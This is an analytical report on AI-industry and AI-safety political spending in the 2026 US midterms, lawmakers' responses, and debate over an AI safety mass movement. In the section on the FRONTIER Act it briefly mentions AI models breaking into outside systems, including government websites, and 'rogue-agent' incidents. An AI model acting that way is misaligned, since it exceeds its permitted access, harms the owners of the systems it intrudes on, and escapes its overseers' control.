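These totals leave out most of what technology investors spent on politics. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. Those donors had many reasons besides AI to prefer one party, but the officials they helped elect also vote on AI.

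### Why win rates do not measure influence

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 (85 percent) had won by the time of NDTV Profit's count, with two races still uncalled. Ten of the 17 candidates backed by Public First won (59 percent). All 11 candidates whom populist groups attacked for their ties to the industry lost. Taken at face value, these results put the populist groups first and Public First, the AI safety group, last.

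But a win shows influence only if the candidate would otherwise have lost. What matters is the difference between two numbers:

influence on results = actual wins − wins expected without the money

Suppose a group backs 48 candidates. Without the group's money, 40 of them would each have a 98 percent chance of winning and the other eight would each have a 50 percent chance, so about 43 would be expected to win (40 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.5 = 43.2). If 41 win, the group can advertise an 85 percent success rate even though its candidates did slightly worse than expected.

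Leading the Future's actual list may not have been very different. According to Stan, it spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Some of the network's primary wins were just as safe. In Texas, American Mission spent $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on another Republican, and both won more than half the vote, which let them avoid a runoff. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* concludes that their races were never close.

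A donor's success rate can also look higher when it is measured by seats rather than dollars. In *Election results*, White assessed primary spending by AI and crypto groups in 88 congressional seats. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of the dollars went to the winning side, because the groups won many cheap contests and lost some expensive ones.

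Spending on a safe seat can still make sense for a group that wants access to lawmakers. Blocking a bill is easier than passing one, so the industry needs only enough members willing to stall or weaken legislation, not a majority that shares its views. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, similarly noted that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

But the candidates the network backed don't always agree with its donors. Donalds publicly supported state AI rules that the donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said AI "could also destroy our kids".

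The national swing to the Democrats makes the remaining results even harder to interpret. These are the closest general-election races that Sataua describes in which either network supported a candidate, with vote shares from the day after the election:

| Race | Candidate | Supported by | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future | Lost, 46.7 to 51.1 |
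| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future | Lost, 45.7 to 51.5 |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future | Lost, 46.8 to 50.1 |
| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future | Won, 51.5 to 46.4 |
| Florida, 25th district | Scott Singer (R) | Public First | Lost, 46.4 to 51.5 |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First | Won, 50.3 to 43.7 |

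Democrats won every one of these races that they entered. Ricketts, the only Republican winner, ran against an independent. Both networks backed Republicans who lost, and in Florida the Democrat backed by the industry network beat a Republican on whom the safety network had spent $857,426. Party was a better predictor of who won these races than network support.

Public First's wider record shows the same pattern. Gage names four Democrats it supported, all of whom won, and five Republicans, of whom only Ricketts won. In a good year for Republicans, those results might have been reversed even if voters' views on AI were the same. The losses are still a setback, because the network's strategy depends on having allies in both parties. In July it had announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches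 $15 million conservative AI project*).

The industry's most embarrassing defeat was in South Carolina, a state Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Graham lost there to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Building the Future, a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, but it only began in the final weeks, when her seat already looked vulnerable. Candidates in trouble attract money, so her defeat doesn't show that the money hurt her, only that it wasn't enough to save her.

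The populists' perfect record is less impressive than it sounds. Tomorrow Together, run by veterans of Democratic politics, opposed six candidates, and Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC funded by technology workers and unions, opposed five. Both opposed Jon Husted in Ohio, so there were ten candidates in all, nine of them Republicans. When a whole party does badly nationwide, nine defeats are closer to one piece of evidence than to nine, and Gage also warns against reading much into them. The tenth candidate was Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat who lost his Los Angeles seat. A Democratic wave can't explain his defeat, but it is only one race.

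A better test would compare candidates who received AI money with similar candidates in similar districts who didn't, and check whether the first group beat their party's usual vote share by more. Even that would miss the effect on politicians who were watching, which both networks say they want most.

### Does AI money hurt the candidates it supports?

In October, Guardrails Alliance started a campaign against AI-backed candidates of both parties in competitive districts, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026). A poll by its sister organization, Guardrails Action, and the progressive firm Data for Progress suggests voters are receptive. Of more than 3,000 likely voters surveyed in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by super PACs "backed by AI companies or their executives",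 as did about three in five Republicans, Common Dreams reports.

More voters were concerned about AI companies and technology executives spending to influence the midterms (about 85 percent) than about spending by the pro-Israel group AIPAC (roughly 72 percent).

A candidate who took the money would lose less support than these numbers suggest, because the poll question, like Quinnipiac's about guardrails, described a hypothetical candidate with no party. The poll's sponsor also had a stake in the result, since it was already urging candidates to refuse the money.

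Voters also can't punish a donor they have never heard of. In an April poll of 2,035 adults for Politico, only 9 percent had heard of Leading the Future, compared with 48 percent for the National Rifle Association, according to Newsmax's *Voters Wary of AI, Crypto as Super PACs Surge* (2026). Nothing in the network's name or its ad for Gober suggests a link to AI, so an opponent has to tell voters about it, as Andrews did in South Carolina.

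Taken literally, the Guardrails Action question also covers AI safety's money. Anthropic is an AI company whose executives have given to Public First's super PACs, and a respondent who objects to AI companies funding candidates has no obvious reason to exempt Anthropic. The result is awkward for a movement that already has an elite image, because Public First's money may help elect its allies while giving their opponents an attack line that three-quarters of voters say they find persuasive.

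Politico's April poll suggests that the penalty may be smaller when the money supports regulation. In hypothetical matchups, people were more willing to vote for candidates whose backers wanted tighter AI rules than for those whose backers wanted looser ones, according to BeInCrypto's *Crypto and AI Industries Pour Millions Into Midterms*. That poll described what the groups wanted, while Guardrails Action's question described who paid. Neither tested the combination that applies to Public First's candidates, who have an unpopular source of money and a popular cause.

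An experiment could test whether voters object to the source of AI money or to its goal. Researchers would show voters the same campaign ad with one of four disclosures, naming either an AI company's executives or small donors as the funders, and either stricter or looser rules as their goal. If naming the executives reduced support for a candidate just as much when the goal was stricter rules, voters would be objecting to the source of the money, and AI safety candidates with such funding would lose as much support as the industry's candidates. If the effect disappeared when the goal was stricter rules, voters would mainly be objecting to the industry's agenda. A further version should add the candidates' parties, to see how much of the effect remains in something closer to a real election.

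Activists already treat the two networks differently. *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign by more than 50 organizations including Indivisible and the Sunrise Movement, asks politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future in particular. Its *Stop AI From Buying Our Elections* calls Leading the Future "the worst of the worst". However, Representative Greg Casar, who supports strict AI rules, asked fellow Democrats to reject money from all AI industry billionaires, which would include Anthropic's founders as well as Andreessen.

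Public First Action does not publish a list of its donors, which makes it harder for the Public First network to claim to be an exception. Carson says the donors include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X, but voters cannot verify this. Leading the Future has a disclosure problem too. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the group moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says broke federal rules. Public First could set itself apart by naming its donors, but many of them probably work at AI companies.

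## Has public pressure changed what lawmakers do?

Public pressure changed what lawmakers did about data centers in 2026. It had less influence on their response to catastrophic risk, where alarming incidents, expert advice and a change of party control in Congress mattered more. By early December, Congress had passed no safety rules for the most powerful AI models, although the leading bills had become much stronger since the summer.

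### How often majorities get their way

Popular policies often fail to become law. The best-known evidence is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), in which the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions that pollsters asked Americans between 1981 and 2002. For each proposed change, they recorded how many middle-income and affluent people supported it, which major interest groups took a side, and whether the government adopted it within four years. When they estimated these influences together, the views of affluent people and interest groups predicted the outcome, while those of middle-income people made almost no difference. A change that one in five affluent people supported had about an 18 percent chance of adoption, compared with about 45 percent if four in five supported it.

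Branham, Soroka and Wlezien objected in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that middle-income and affluent people agreed on about 90 percent of these questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, affluent people got their way 53 percent of the time and middle-income people 47 percent. Gilens and Page answer that people who get what they want only because richer people want it too have no influence of their own. In a response quoted on Election Law Blog, they accepted that some of the criticism was sensible but restated their finding that less well-off Americans have essentially no influence on policy.

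AI is a hard case for either side of this dispute because rich people and organized groups are themselves divided over it. When lawmakers do what most people want on AI, they may also be doing what Anthropic, the teachers' unions or the state attorneys general want.

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated opinion in each state on 39 policies and found that state policy matched majority opinion only about half the time. Greater support made a policy more likely, but a bare majority was often not enough. Policy followed opinion more closely on salient issues. A later study, *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, confirmed this gap between policy and opinion with newer data but found that it had shrunk somewhat on seven prominent health and immigration policies. States were more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion when the majority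 was large.

Individual legislators do a little better than that. Matsusaka (2024) studied 32 state laws that citizens had forced onto the ballot, comparing 4,094 legislators' votes with those of their own districts. Legislators had voted with the district's majority 66 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. The figure may be higher for ordinary laws, since these were disliked enough for someone to petition against them.

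If AI is like other issues, opinion should have had little effect on policy while few people were paying attention, and more in 2026.

### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz had proposed the ban, which would have cost states federal money if they enforced such laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wrote the amendment that removed it.

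The outcome of the vote matched public opinion. In a May 2025 survey cited in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), more than 70 percent of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, said public opinion was the reason for the vote. He told Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, that people want AI but also want protection from abuse.

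But few voters seem to have been following the issue. Google searches for "AI regulation" did not jump until August, after the vote. State officials, though, were defending their own powers, and 17 Republican governors had signed a letter against the ban. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Georgia Republican, opposed a similar proposal that autumn, citing states' rights. Public opinion made the vote easy for senators, but organized opposition from the states probably did more to bring it about.

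The margin also overstates senators' opposition to the ban. Cruz himself voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail, but by September he was calling the idea "not at all dead", according to *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025).

### Trump's order against state laws

After Congress again declined to restrict state AI laws that autumn, President Trump tried to do so by executive order. The order, signed on December 11, 2025, directed the Justice Department to challenge "onerous" state laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states that had them. Governors and lawmakers in both parties objected, as Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) describe in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said an executive order could not block states from regulating AI and that Florida would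 continue to do so.

Sanders and Schneier argue that the executive order served industry lobbyists at voters' expense. They cite a December 2025 Navigator Research poll in which support for more AI regulation exceeded opposition by 48 points. The order is a good example of lobbying prevailing over public opinion, which is easier with an executive order because nobody in Congress has to vote for it.

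Still, the administration did not completely ignore the public. David Sacks said it would leave state laws on children's online safety alone. Few AI rules protect a more sympathetic group, and attacking these laws would have been hard to defend.

Sanders and Schneier overstate the order's effect when they write that it "neutered" the states. The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws and two other agencies' contributions were stalled that spring, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. States kept passing laws. The clearest sign of an effect came from Colorado, where xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department had both sued over the state's 2024 AI law. Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement in May, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's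 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but Polis had been uneasy about the original law since signing it.

### California's and New York's safety laws

Most voters wanted rules like those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047, and in 2025, when he signed SB 53. Public support alone therefore can't explain why one bill failed and the other succeeded.

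The main change between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53 was in the bills themselves. After the veto, Newsom asked a panel of academics for advice, and SB 53 followed much of it. The new bill relied on disclosure instead of making developers liable for catastrophic harm, as SB 1047 would have done. Anthropic endorsed it. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order, but only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and reduced the fines. Experts and companies shaped both laws, and public support made it politically safe to sign them.

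At least 22 elected leaders called for regulation within 24 hours of Jacob Coxon's resignation and warning on September 8, 2026, according to The Big Picture's *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026). The day after the resignation, Newsom's office announced that he had signed two bills that set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. The legislature had already passed them, so the resignation can explain only the timing and publicity of the signing.

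The 22 leaders acted before any pollster could have measured the public's reaction, so they were responding to the warning itself or to how they expected voters to react. Several were possible 2028 presidential candidates, so expectations about voters probably played some part.

### New York's data center moratorium

Public pressure best explains another law that Hochul signed in 2026, the first statewide moratorium on data centers. The advocate Juliana Keeping mentions the moratorium in the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* (2026) and cites a Gallup poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed data centers in their area. She also cites a count of at least 430 Facebook groups, with more than 525,000 members, that oppose data centers. Hochul was running for re-election that November.

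The AI industry wanted more data centers, so its lobbying can't explain the law. Hochul also acted without an accident or a whistleblower to prompt her. Environmental groups had pressed for limits, but an angry public supported them. We have no direct evidence of what persuaded Hochul.

Weigel reported in *The year tech started losing* (2026) that by August the backlash had also turned candidates in both parties into AI skeptics. Keeping saw the summer primaries as proof that voters were punishing supporters of data centers, but the results in Kansas were mixed. The Democrat who was friendlier to data centers lost the nomination for governor, while Republicans nominated Ty Masterson despite attacks on him over tax breaks for data centers.

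### How the FRONTIER Act changed

In Congress, the dispute over preempting state AI laws became part of a bill about catastrophic risk. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would exempt large AI companies for three years from state laws on how they build their models. In return, the companies would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors to check every six months that they were following the plans, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

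The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model had to cause that harm by helping to develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducting a cyberattack or acting without meaningful human oversight, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

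The draft covered so many subjects that up to eight House committees would have had to consider it, so its authors split it into 11 bills. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23. By mid-September, none of the bills had reached the House floor, which Obernolte called "a frustratingly slow process" (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

September 2026 was a good test of whether events and public concern were enough to get Congress to act. AI companies disclosed more cases of their models breaking into outside systems, including government websites, and most Americans told pollsters they were worried. Irwin (2026) complained in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that the Senate was still on its August recess at the start of the month. After it returned, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills,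 according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Trump, who had called the warnings a "hoax", instead signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six companies on September 29. The companies agreed to internal controls and independent auditors. But the incidents moved some Republicans. In early October, Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee responsible for the FRONTIER Act, supported a "kill switch" for AI models that go rogue, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

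The bigger change came on November 19, 16 days after the election, when Trahan published an outline of a new FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which a federal law overrides only weaker state laws. If the federal rule gave companies ten days to report a serious incident, a state's three-day deadline would still apply, but another state's twenty-day deadline would give way to the federal one. The July version would have barred both states from setting new reporting duties of their own.

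Obernolte had not agreed to the change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him. Public opinion on AI had barely moved since the summer, but Democrats had won the House and no longer needed a Republican partner to pass a bill there. The election made the stronger bill possible, though most voters had based their choice on prices and the president. The incidents seem to have shaped the bill's contents, since the new version expands incident reporting and adds audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors with little human involvement.

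### What the new majorities promise

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January. On AI, they agree most about holding investigations. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale, a law firm that advises technology companies, expects hearings and subpoenas on chip exports, military AI and how companies test their models.

There is less agreement on legislation. By December 4, there were three serious bills on frontier models, meaning the most advanced AI systems. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*:

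| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests the models | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan (D) | Independent organizations | Set up federal evaluations, without binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Independent organizations | Require a license before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) | Government evaluators working inside companies | Set binding standards and let regulators limit how fast a model's abilities grow |

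All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest but point out that most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

Some Democrats want to go further. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with them, and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligence, AI that exceeds human abilities. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) quotes one party insider as saying, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." The paper describes progressives who want moratoriums and worker protections, business-friendly members who prefer milder versions of both, a group that wants to start with disclosure rules most people accept, and another that has adopted the AI safety lobby's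 demands.

Lawmakers also disagree over who should write the law. Some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel because it would take work away from their own committees. The three main bills take the same position on preemption, but Congress as a whole has not agreed on it, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

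Nat Purser, whose research institute wants mandatory audits of frontier developers, told AP she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier because the public was more engaged and states were passing laws aggressively. The state laws suggest that public pressure could also affect federal rules indirectly. Voters may find it easier to influence a state legislature, and as state laws accumulate, companies have a reason to want a federal one.

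### What Republicans concluded

Republicans drew different lessons from their losses. On November 11, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri urged his colleagues to pass a national moratorium on data centers before they lost control of the Senate. He was the highest-ranking Republican to support one, according to a Politico report quoted in The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*.

Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) describes Hawley's call for a moratorium as a reaction to the election results. But he had already co-sponsored a bill in February to make data centers supply their own power, so the election probably gave him a better argument more than it changed his mind. The conservative site Townhall, in *Republican Senator Josh Hawley Has Called for a Nationwide Data Center Moratorium* (2026), accused him of sacrificing long-term growth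 for short-term political gain.

Several Republican activists said the party had to distance itself from technology billionaires. *الولايات المتحدة تنقلب على أباطرة وادي السيليكون*, a Financial Times report by Miller and Morris published in Arabic, quotes the strategist Brendan Steinhauser, the activist Amy Kremer, and Janet Kelly, who leads a conservative group that favors AI regulation. All three were already campaigning against AI companies or for tighter rules, so their reaction is weak evidence of what Republicans outside those campaigns think.

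Newsweek scored every member of Congress from 1, an AI skeptic, to 5, an AI booster, and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated were boosters (*Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026)). This would be evidence that voters punished boosters for their stance on AI if boosters had lost more often than other Republicans in equally competitive seats. If most Republicans in such seats were boosters, then most of the losers would be too, whatever voters thought of AI.

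Trump did not change course after the election. He wrote that he was completely behind "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, and would work with states that wanted to get rich from it, according to Lidovky.cz's *Budu spolupracovat se státy, které chtějí zbohatnout díky AI, napsal Trump*. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, had predicted that a strong AI law would pass within months and that Trump, who hates losing, might sign it. His administration has become more willing to supervise the most powerful models, and its new AI task force gave developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, but signing a law written by Democrats would be a bigger step.

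### How the companies adjusted

AI companies made their biggest concessions before the election. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow down. Four customers soon sued several AI companies, arguing that a coordinated slowdown violated antitrust law. OpenAI still went further later that month, pausing training of its most capable models and holding back a new one. The companies acted after the rogue-agent incidents and warnings from employees, so voters were at most a secondary reason. The lawsuit is one reason some companies might prefer a legal requirement to a voluntary pledge.

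After the election, companies mostly changed their approach to Washington. OpenAI planned to rename data centers "AI compute campuses", and Meta was building a team to improve its ties with Democrats, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. Miller and Morris report that OpenAI had hired the lobbyist Jessica Schumer, daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader. None of these steps commits either company to any rule.

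The industry's main demand has not changed either. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, still wants a single national standard. It estimates that overriding state laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions.

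### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

Democrats and Republicans in Congress are far apart on data centers but not on most other AI questions. On Newsweek's five-point scale, Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, but the parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. These results can be consistent with the NOTUS survey in June, which found most Republicans positive about AI and most Democrats critical, because NOTUS judged members' overall attitude. A Republican who is enthusiastic about AI can still want companies to report accidents.

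The parties still work together on AI safety. In November, House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members. Hawley and Murphy have a bill that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents.

A partisan fight would have some advantages for AI safety. Voters who trusted both parties about equally on AI would see a clearer choice, and one party would have a reason to keep the issue in the news. Democrats could also pass a stronger bill in the House than Obernolte would accept.

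Without Republican support, Democrats could not get most bills through the Senate or override a veto by Trump. With 56 seats, they need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most Senate bills require. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. If every Democrat voted to override, they would still need 11 Republican senators and at least 31 Republican representatives. A law passed on party lines would also be an obvious target for the next Republican majority.

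Trump has already tried to make AI a partisan issue. In September, he blamed "Radical Left Dumocrats" for concern about data centers and AI risk. If Republican voters follow him, as voters often do with their party's president, Republican members of Congress will find it harder to support even rules they privately favor.

### Which worries become law

Catastrophic risk accounts for only a small part of recent AI legislation. California's governor signed laws on all four major worries in September 2026, as Lau and colleagues report, and Congress has proposals on each. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists many of the federal ones:

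| Worry | California laws signed in September 2026 | Proposals in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Two, on AI evaluators and auditors | Frontier safety bills, kill switches, a ban on superintelligence |
| Children | 13 on online safety, including rules for companion chatbots | More than a dozen bills that a House subcommittee advanced in December 2025 |
| Jobs | Some worker protections, including a ban on leaving firing decisions to AI alone | A retraining fund and a commission to study the job market |
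| Data centers | Seven, on energy and water use | Disclosure rules, protection for electricity customers, a moratorium |

The number of laws shows where legislators find it easiest to act, though it is a poor measure of the laws' importance. Protecting children has support in both parties, and even the Trump administration exempted child protection from its attack on state laws. One of the California laws also requires outside child safety audits of companion chatbots, and some advocates hope regulators will later use this kind of power against catastrophic risks.

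On data centers, the Senate voted 73 to 25 on November 9 to advance a bill that includes protections for electricity customers. The vote may partly reflect public pressure, since it came six days after the election, but the bill also changes federal permitting, which many senators wanted for other reasons.

Lawmakers have responded less to public concern about jobs. Warnings about job losses do best in message tests, yet most of the federal proposals would only study the problem or retrain people who have already lost their jobs. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed several bills that unions supported, including one to restrict replacing mental health workers with AI. Lawmakers can require chatbot companies to add parental controls without much dispute, but there is no similar agreement on how to protect jobs, and employers of every kind would resist limits on automation.

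Irwin and colleagues expect voters in 2028 to judge Democrats on whether their AI policies have improved daily life. That gives the new majorities a reason to start with electricity bills and children's chatbots, where voters can notice a difference. They have less reason to devote scarce floor time and Republican votes to preventing a catastrophe.

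## Would a mass movement give AI safety legitimacy or damage it?

A mass movement could show lawmakers that many voters care about catastrophic risk, which expert briefings can't do. It could also tie AI safety's experts to people and demands they don't control. Neither prediction has had a proper test, because the movement was still tiny in December 2026. Its largest known protest, in London, drew roughly 1,000 people.

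### The case against building one

Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good. He wrote just before Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, when organizations in the field were starting to recruit and train activists.

He argues that movements hold together around simple, fixed demands, but useful AI policy keeps changing. If activists had united behind a halt at the level of GPT-4, or behind rules for every model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, newer models and training methods would already have made the demand unworkable. Britain's campaign to leave the European Union united people with very different complaints, but it could not rally them behind another cause afterwards. Milder policies, such as whistleblower protections, rarely inspire crowds,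 though experts can adjust them as the technology changes.

Members would also struggle to tell whether they were winning. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to speed limits without anyone feeling betrayed. Nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling. Some apparent victories might make things worse, for example if companies stopped releasing their most advanced models but kept using them internally.

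Leicht expects a mass movement for AI safety to drift toward whatever angers its members most, such as job losses or the power of technology companies. Politicians could then satisfy it with laws that do little about catastrophic risk.

Leicht also thinks a movement would damage the public support that AI safety already has. He argues that the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the ban on state AI laws because the opposition, voiced by figures such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, looked genuine. If donors had been organizing right-wing populists beforehand, the ban's supporters could have dismissed the angry calls as bought. A common objection is that votes count no matter who persuaded the voter. Leicht answers that politicians treat activists as a sign of a much larger public mood and aren't after the activists' own 5,000 votes.

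This argument can be written as a simple calculation:

odds that anger is widespread = odds before the protest × (chance of a protest if anger is widespread ÷ chance of one if it isn't)

Suppose unpaid protests happen 60 percent of the time when anger is widespread and 10 percent of the time when it isn't. A senator who starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that anger is widespread should raise that estimate to about 86 percent after seeing one. If donors' money raises the protest rates to 80 and 50 percent, the estimate should rise to only about 62 percent. A protest is then much weaker evidence of widespread anger, even if everyone who attends is sincere.

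The Senate vote is a weak example, because few voters seem to have followed it and state officials had their own reasons to object. But the calculation doesn't depend on the vote. The calculation also suggests a remedy, which is to rely on actions that money can't easily produce, such as residents winning a local referendum.

Leicht also worries that because most people know little about AI safety, a movement's most extreme members could come to define it. He accepts that radical activists sometimes help moderates, but only when the public sees the two as separate, which is difficult when both depend on the same donors. He prefers narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as artists, workers or the young. He cites Encode as a model, which has combined youth advocacy with support for laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

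### The case for a broader base

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (April 2026) argues that the field has already tried doing without "normies", the ordinary people outside its circle. For years, researchers and donors avoided publicity, partly because they feared that talk of superintelligence would start a race to build it. They had some reason to fear this, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. But their silence left public anger for industry lobbyists, populist politicians and a few violent individuals to exploit.

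Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing support for the populist campaign Humans First, made the political version of this argument to Transformer. He argues that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that the organized groups that take part will shape the result. AI safety can't match the industry's money, so it needs allies with many supporters. Extinction ranks last among the public's AI worries in the Seismic Foundation's polling, so it is unlikely to attract those allies by itself. McCoy would therefore organize around jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. He thinks the problems in these areas all stem from a small group of unaccountable billionaires gaining too much power.

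The last step is the weakest, because McCoy's diagnosis gives people a common opponent but doesn't guarantee that they will want the same laws. Someone who wants to curb billionaires might be content with higher taxes on AI companies, or with a union contract, while the companies kept training the same dangerous models.

Leicht and McCoy both want organized groups with their own concerns, but they disagree about whether to join these groups into a single cause that includes extinction risk. Leicht fears that such an "omnicause" would drop extinction risk before any other concern. McCoy thinks the law will leave it out anyway if those campaigning on it stay out of the coalition.

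One episode supports both views. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer from Baltimore, to lead its public engagement because he could talk to people outside the field. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after podcast clips surfaced in which he described burning down AI companies' labs as the "proper reaction" to their race. The way he talked had made him a liability to an expert organization. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down.

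### What organizers say in reply

PauseAI campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI. *One year of PauseAI UK* argues that putting this demand in the group's name guards against watering it down. A pause is also broad enough to remain relevant as the technology changes, more so than a limit on computing power. The British group leaves treaty drafting to specialists and supports smaller measures, such as making developers liable for harm. That answers part of Leicht's objection, but a lawmaker who offers mandatory testing still needs to know whether members will reward it or call it a betrayal.

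PauseAI's leaders argue in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026) that without an organized movement, growing public worry will find "more diffuse or more hostile outlets", which could make caring about AI safety look disreputable. They also say that experts' advice fails when politicians don't hear about the issue from voters. They report that the European lawmaker Saskia Bricmont agreed with them at a Brussels conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support. In Australia, an aide told a PauseAI volunteer that no constituent had ever raised AI with the office.

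A mathematics teacher who is a founding director of PauseAI Australia commented on the same post that there is a real danger of becoming a general anti-AI group. He estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. Organizers try to bring every conversation with politicians and journalists back to extinction.

That discipline weakens a movement's claim to speak for its members. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* urges advocates to go to town halls, unions and churches and treat the people there as equals. People treated as equals can change the agenda. Giving them more say strengthens the movement's claim to represent them, but its founders can be less certain that it will keep asking for what the founders want. PauseAI has mostly chosen control. Its national chapters decide how to campaign but may not contradict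 the central organization's positions. This protects the message but weakens any claim that it came from the members.

### How big is the movement?

AI safety protests have grown quickly from almost nothing:

| Protest | Organizer | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| London, summer 2025 | PauseAI | A few dozen |
| London, February 2026 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug | About 300 |
| San Francisco, March 2026 | Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200 |
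| San Francisco, July 2026 | Stop the AI Race | Between 200 and 400 |
| London, November 2026 | PauseAI UK | Hundreds, perhaps 1,000 |

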